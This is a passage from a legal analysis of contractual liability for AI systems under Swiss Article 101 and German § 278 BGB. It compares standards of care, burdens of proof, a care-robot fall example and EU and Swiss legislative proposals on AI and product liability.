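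This system standard could also leave the customer worse off. If the robot's class met every technical standard, the owner of the vase would get nothing, even though a careful human cleaner would have avoided the table. A stricter version would compare the robot's act with what a faultless system of the same kind would have done. Almost every error would then count as a breach, even one no human professional could have avoided.

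Yacoubian discusses the concern that a system standard creates de facto liability for results (faktische Erfolgshaftung), and the related objection that it burdens the debtor with the manufacturer's risk. The concern is justified for the stricter version of the standard, which a Swiss court could hardly adopt without giving up hypothetical reproach. In Germany, Hacker would leave any liability without fault to the legislature and thinks it should fall on manufacturers if the legislature introduces it.

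Lohmann and Preßler also start from the human standard, and think it still works when a system does a human job better than people do. Courts would then have to decide whether to demand the better performance, a question on which Lohmann and Preßler cite Wagner and Luyken. The standard fails when a system does a job in a fundamentally different way or does work that no person has done. For example, if a bank promises to compare each payment from a client's account with millions of others within a second, a court has no careful clerk with whom to compare the system.

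For such cases Lohmann and Preßler would consider a digital standard of care. Hacker doubts that one is workable while AI develops so quickly and openly. Lohmann and Preßler reply that differences in how systems are trained and used are the reason to have a standard, and that human helpers also react differently from one another. Their reply explains why courts may need a digital standard, but not where courts would find one.

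The contract may provide a higher standard, because both Lohmann and Preßler's reading of § 278 and the Swiss test depend on the care the other party can expect. If a hospital charges extra for a diagnostic system it describes as more accurate than any specialist, it can hardly excuse a missed tumour by showing that most specialists would have missed it too. But the patient can expect only the accuracy the hospital promised, not a system that never errs, so the higher standard does not become liability without fault.

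### What the creditor must prove

If Article 101 applies by analogy, the creditor does not have to show that the debtor chose or supervised the system badly. According to Yacoubian, the creditor must prove a hypothetical breach of duty and that it caused the damage. The bank's client would have to show that the system exceeded the agreed limit on shares, that a careful adviser would have kept to that limit, and that following the advice caused the loss. It is irrelevant why the system made the recommendation, which helps the client if even the system's developers cannot explain it.

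In Germany, § 280 BGB presumes that a debtor who breached a duty was responsible for the breach. Hacker would use this presumption where it is hard to tell whether a human would have been at fault. The presumption may help the creditor less than it seems to, because someone who promises a service often owes careful work and not a particular result. The creditor then has to prove a lack of care to establish the breach.

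*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), warns that injured parties will often struggle to prove an AI user's negligence. It considers § 630h(1) BGB, which reverses the burden of proof in medical cases, applicable to AI-supported examinations and diagnostic systems. The provision presumes an error when a risk that the practitioner could fully control has caused the injury. It is doubtful whether a self-learning system is such a risk, since one reason for treating it like a helper is that nobody can fully predict it. Yacoubian examines the same problem of control in Swiss law, and also whether debtors must keep and hand over logs of the system's operation.

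The research service also reports a decision by the Kiel Regional Court on a platform that published false, AI-generated information damaging to a business. The court held the operator liable as the user of the software, because it had deliberately used its own AI system to answer search queries and the system was inadequately trained for such cases. With this reasoning, a court does not need to treat the software as a helper, but the reasoning does not cover a debtor whose system was adequately trained.

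### The care home resident

Lohmann and Preßler illustrate the standard of care with a care home resident who falls because a care robot left her unattended for a moment, an example they modelled on a decision of the Karlsruhe Higher Regional Court. Under § 278 or Article 101, applied by analogy, the home is liable only if nursing standards required uninterrupted supervision in her case. The robot's conduct is measured against what an average human carer should have done.

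The following details are invented. Suppose first that the resident walks steadily and her care plan requires a check every half hour. The robot leaves for two minutes, and she gets up and falls. A human carer could also have left the room, so the home owes nothing.

Now suppose she has fallen twice that week and the plan requires someone beside her whenever she is out of bed. The robot helps her up, wrongly registers that she has sat down, and leaves. She falls twenty seconds later and breaks her hip. A carer who walked away would have breached the duty of supervision, so the home is liable by analogy even if it chose, maintained and monitored the robot properly.

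A system standard could change the result for the steadier resident. Suppose the robot has a sensor that can normally detect an imminent fall from the next room, but it fails to react this time. The failure is irrelevant under the human standard, since no carer in the next room could have noticed. The home would be liable under the stricter system standard. If the home had promised fall detection in the contract, the resident might have a claim even under the human standard, because she could then expect more than a human carer's attention.

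The resident who needed constant supervision would have to prove that she needed it, that the robot left, and that someone beside her would have prevented the fall. Her care plan and medical records should establish the need. To prove when the robot left, she may depend on its log, which the home holds.

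## What would new legislation change?

Parliament could settle the dispute over Article 101 with one sentence, which Lohmann and Preßler have drafted. Most other plans for AI liability, in Switzerland and the European Union, deal with manufacturers or injured third parties, so they would still leave the careful bank's client with the CHF 20,000 loss.

### A clause for "technical applications"

The Swiss draft would apply the rule on auxiliaries *correspondingly* (entsprechend) to a debtor who has a "technical application" (technische Applikation) perform an obligation. Drafters use this term to extend a rule to a new case with any necessary adjustments. The German draft would add a similar sentence to § 278 BGB and replace "persons" in that section with Erfüllungsgehilfe, the usual word for a helper, which the BGB already uses elsewhere.

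The word "correspondingly" would remove the objections about legal capacity and fault, because parliament itself would have ordered the extension to AI systems. Lohmann and Preßler describe the clause as a statutory version of their argument for the analogy.

The proposal goes further than the Basler Kommentar would, because its term "technical application" covers simple machines as well as advanced AI. A client whose robo-advisor works through a fixed questionnaire would have the same claim as one whose robo-advisor learns, so courts would not have to decide which systems count as learning. The term is meant to be open enough for courts to deal with new ways of dividing up work.

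Lohmann and Preßler limit the clause to uses of technology that create a delegation risk, so a bank would not be liable for every lift and server. The Swiss wording expresses this limit fairly well because the application itself must perform the obligation. The German wording is looser, requiring only that the debtor use an application to perform, which would include a cleaning firm's use of a vacuum cleaner.

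The Swiss draft mentions only the performance of an obligation, whereas Article 101 also covers helpers through whom someone exercises a contractual right. If a tenant's cleaning robot ruins the parquet, the landlord could rely on the draft clause only by arguing that the robot was performing the tenant's duty to look after the flat. Adding the exercise of contractual rights to the clause would fix this.

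The clause would establish only that using technology can lead to liability under Article 101. Courts would still have to decide, case by case, whether a system functioned as a delegate or a tool, and what standard of care applied to it.

Exclusion clauses would also remain a problem. Lohmann and Preßler point out in a footnote that the contested second paragraph of Article 101 would apply to technical applications too. A bank could then exclude liability for its automated adviser as widely as it now can for its human advisers.

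A clause excluding liability for AI systems under paragraph 2 would harm clients less than it appears to. The client of a careful bank would recover nothing, which is also the result today if Article 101 covers only persons. The client of a grossly careless bank could still sue for the bank's own gross negligence, for which no clause can exclude liability. Parliament could exempt technical applications from paragraph 2, although banks could then exclude liability for a human adviser's gross error but not for the same error by software. Restricting paragraph 2 for both would be more consistent.

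If parliament debated and rejected a clause extending Article 101 to AI systems, opponents of applying the article to them by analogy could cite the vote as a deliberate decision to leave machines out.

### Defective things and matching liability

Article 5.230 of the Belgian Civil Code covers a debtor's use of a defective thing. A rule of this kind avoids the dispute over whether a machine can be an auxiliary, because a machine is clearly a thing. It also covers equipment that performs nothing on its own, such as a crane with a cracked hook. But it requires a defect, and a single bad recommendation does not prove one. A system that gives unsuitable advice once in ten thousand cases may be as good as any on the market. Under Article 101, the client would only have to show that this piece of advice fell short of what the bank had promised, not that the system was defective.

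In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission came closer to the Swiss proposal. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, it recommended that a firm using autonomous technology as the functional equivalent of human auxiliaries be liable to the same extent as it would be for them. The group would have judged the technology by the human standard until machines outperformed people, and after that by comparable available technology.

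The group was mainly concerned with liability outside contract, where treating an AI system like a human auxiliary may do little for the injured person. A Swiss employer can avoid tort liability under Article 55 by proving due care, and so could an operator treated the same way. In contract, the same principle leads to Article 101, which would make the bank liable even if it had been careful. The recommendation therefore supports the analogy in principle, though the group did not write it for cases like that of the bank's client.

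### Strict liability, fault and defects

Other legislation would not treat the machine as a helper at all. The table compares three such approaches with the draft clause.

| Rule | Who pays | For what damage | What the claimant must prove | Does the bank's client recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft clause for Article 101 | The debtor | Loss caused by the poor performance, including financial loss | Performance below the promised care, and causation | Yes |
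| Strict liability for operators, on the model of motor vehicles | The operator | Injury and damage to property | That the operation caused the damage | No |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | The provider or user at fault | Damage outside contract | Fault, with help on evidence and causation | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | The manufacturer and some others in the supply chain | Injury, damage to property, loss of data | A defect and causation, with help on both | No |

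Swiss law imposes strict liability on the keepers of cars and aircraft, who must also carry insurance. The Bundesamt für Justiz cites the Swiss law professor Isabelle Wildhaber for the view that a new fault-based rule on AI would add little in Switzerland, because strict liability already protects the victims of many AI applications better. The Bundesamt gives self-driving cars and drones as examples. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems generally, but the Commission did not take this up.

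Care robots and robo-advisors are not vehicles, so parliament would have to create a new strict liability for them. The resident who walked steadily and fell while the robot was out of the room has no claim against the care home under Article 101, but she might have one under strict liability if the law treated her fall as a result of the robot's operation.

Strict liability suits advice less well. If Parliament extended it to financial loss, a client would need to prove only that the advice caused the loss, so a bank would owe compensation even for sensible advice that happened to lose money. Under the test of hypothetical reproach, the bank is liable only if the advice was bad.

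### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help claimants who could not find out how the system that had harmed them worked. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose their records, provided the claimant had shown that the claim was plausible and had tried to get the evidence without the court's help. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed a breach of its duty of care. The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

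Under the proposed EU AI Liability Directive, claimants would normally still have had to prove fault, which the bank's client cannot do if the bank was careful. In any case, the proposal expressly excluded contractual liability. The Bundesamt für Justiz called the proposal's future uncertain in August 2024, and the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

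Swiss procedure already provides some of the same help, and it applies to contract claims as well. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz, a party must hand over documents that its opponent identifies precisely, and cannot refuse merely to protect itself from civil liability. The care home resident could therefore demand the robot's log for the evening of her fall, but not a general search of the home's files. If the home refused without good reason, the court would take the refusal into account when weighing the evidence, which is weaker than the presumption in the abandoned directive.

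Swiss courts also accept a lower standard of proof for causation where the nature of the matter makes strict proof impossible or unreasonable to expect. Because the bank's client is claiming less than CHF 30,000, the case would follow a simplified procedure in which the judge questions the parties more actively.

All this helps a claimant to show what a system did. It does not supply a reason for holding a careful debtor liable.

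### The revised Product Liability Directive

The second European measure, proposed the same day in 2022, became law as Directive 2024/2853. It replaces the product liability rules of 1985, and member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026. In a written statement on the German bill, the scholar Wagner lists among its main changes that the term "product" now covers software and connected services, and that sales platforms and other intermediaries can be liable. The Bundesamt für Justiz explains that a defect can now also lie in a faulty update or poor cybersecurity, since manufacturers often keep control of a digital product after selling it.

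Germany is transposing the directive through a new Product Liability Act. The federal government sent its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026) to parliament in February. A press release of 9 October, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the Bundestag had passed the bill that week. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) reported on 1 December that the new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and let consumers claim for lost data. The law firm McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, written while the act was still a draft, explains that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. Many AI systems now in use will therefore stay under the old law for some time.

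The directive would help the resident who needed constant supervision. If the robot left her because a faulty sensor registered that she had sat down, she could sue its manufacturer for her broken hip without proving carelessness. She would have to show a defect, but the directive makes this easier through disclosure duties and presumptions. She could also sue the home under § 278 by analogy, without having to show a defect.

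The directive changes nothing for the bank's client, because it does not cover purely financial loss. Even if the bank had written the software itself and so counted as its manufacturer, it would owe the client nothing under the directive.

### Swiss product liability

The directive does not bind Switzerland. The Swiss Product Liability Act of 1993 largely follows the European rules of 1985. Swiss scholars have argued for years over whether the act covers software without a physical product attached, and the Bundesgericht had not decided the point by August 2024. In recent work, most scholars say that it does, despite the wording of the act, but want parliament to clarify this. The Bundesamt für Justiz agreed in 2024 that the act would need modernising. At that time, neither the government nor parliament had taken a position on a revision.

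Since then, proposals have concentrated on online trade. In March 2026 the trade association HANDELSVERBAND.swiss (2026) backed a parliamentary initiative to widen the act's definition of a manufacturer so that online platforms are liable for faulty products. In June the government opened a consultation on a different statute, the Product Safety Act. IT Reseller's *Bundesrat will Produktsicherheit im Onlinehandel verschärfen* (2026) describes plans to require online sellers to provide warnings and product identification. That statute governs which products may be sold and how, not who compensates the buyer.

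The government is also working on the law of sale. In 2023 both chambers of parliament instructed it to draft new warranty rules, and it had already supported a duty to keep digital products up to date. This duty would be contractual, so it could cover financial loss. But it is designed for people who buy digital products, and the bank's client bought advice. The bank might benefit more if it bought its AI adviser from a supplier that failed to provide a promised correction, and if the new rules covered business customers.

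### The government's plans for AI

The government has long been reluctant to write statutes for particular technologies. The Bundesamt für Justiz explains that the open general clauses of Swiss private law can accommodate technical change, whereas rules tied to technical details quickly become outdated and can create the gaps they were meant to prevent. This is a fair objection to a statute that defines machine learning, but it is much weaker against Lohmann and Preßler's clause, which defines no technology and would apply equally to a vending machine and a language model.

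BAKOM, the Federal Office of Communications, prepared an overview of regulatory options for the government's decision on AI in February 2025. The government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to amend statutes sector by sector where possible. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* described the strategy as a light-touch approach that put promoting business first and left protective rules for later. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025. The convention applies primarily to state bodies, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), so it is unlikely to bring new rules on private contracts.

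The government originally wanted to put a draft out for public consultation by the end of 2026. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, published on 28 October 2026, the consultation on the binding rules is now due in spring 2027, and the Bundesamt für Justiz is responsible for them. The general rules are to cover only matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement them. The government has also published a survey of measures in individual sectors and a toolkit for companies and associations that want to write their own AI codes.

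Nothing in this outline affects Article 101. Because the government wants to regulate by sector, a change to the statutes on financial services or health care could still impose liability on banks or hospitals that use AI. A rule for banks would not help the care home resident, but Article 101 already applies to both contracts.

The convention could affect contract claims indirectly. The Bundesamt für Justiz expects that general rules adopted to implement it, for example on the transparency of AI systems, would often improve protection in civil liability too. If such a rule required private firms to document how a system reached its recommendation, the bank's client could name the document and demand it in court. The document might show fault by the bank, such as an ignored warning. If it showed only that a well-supervised system had made a mistake, the client would still have to argue that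 Article 101 applies to AI systems by analogy.
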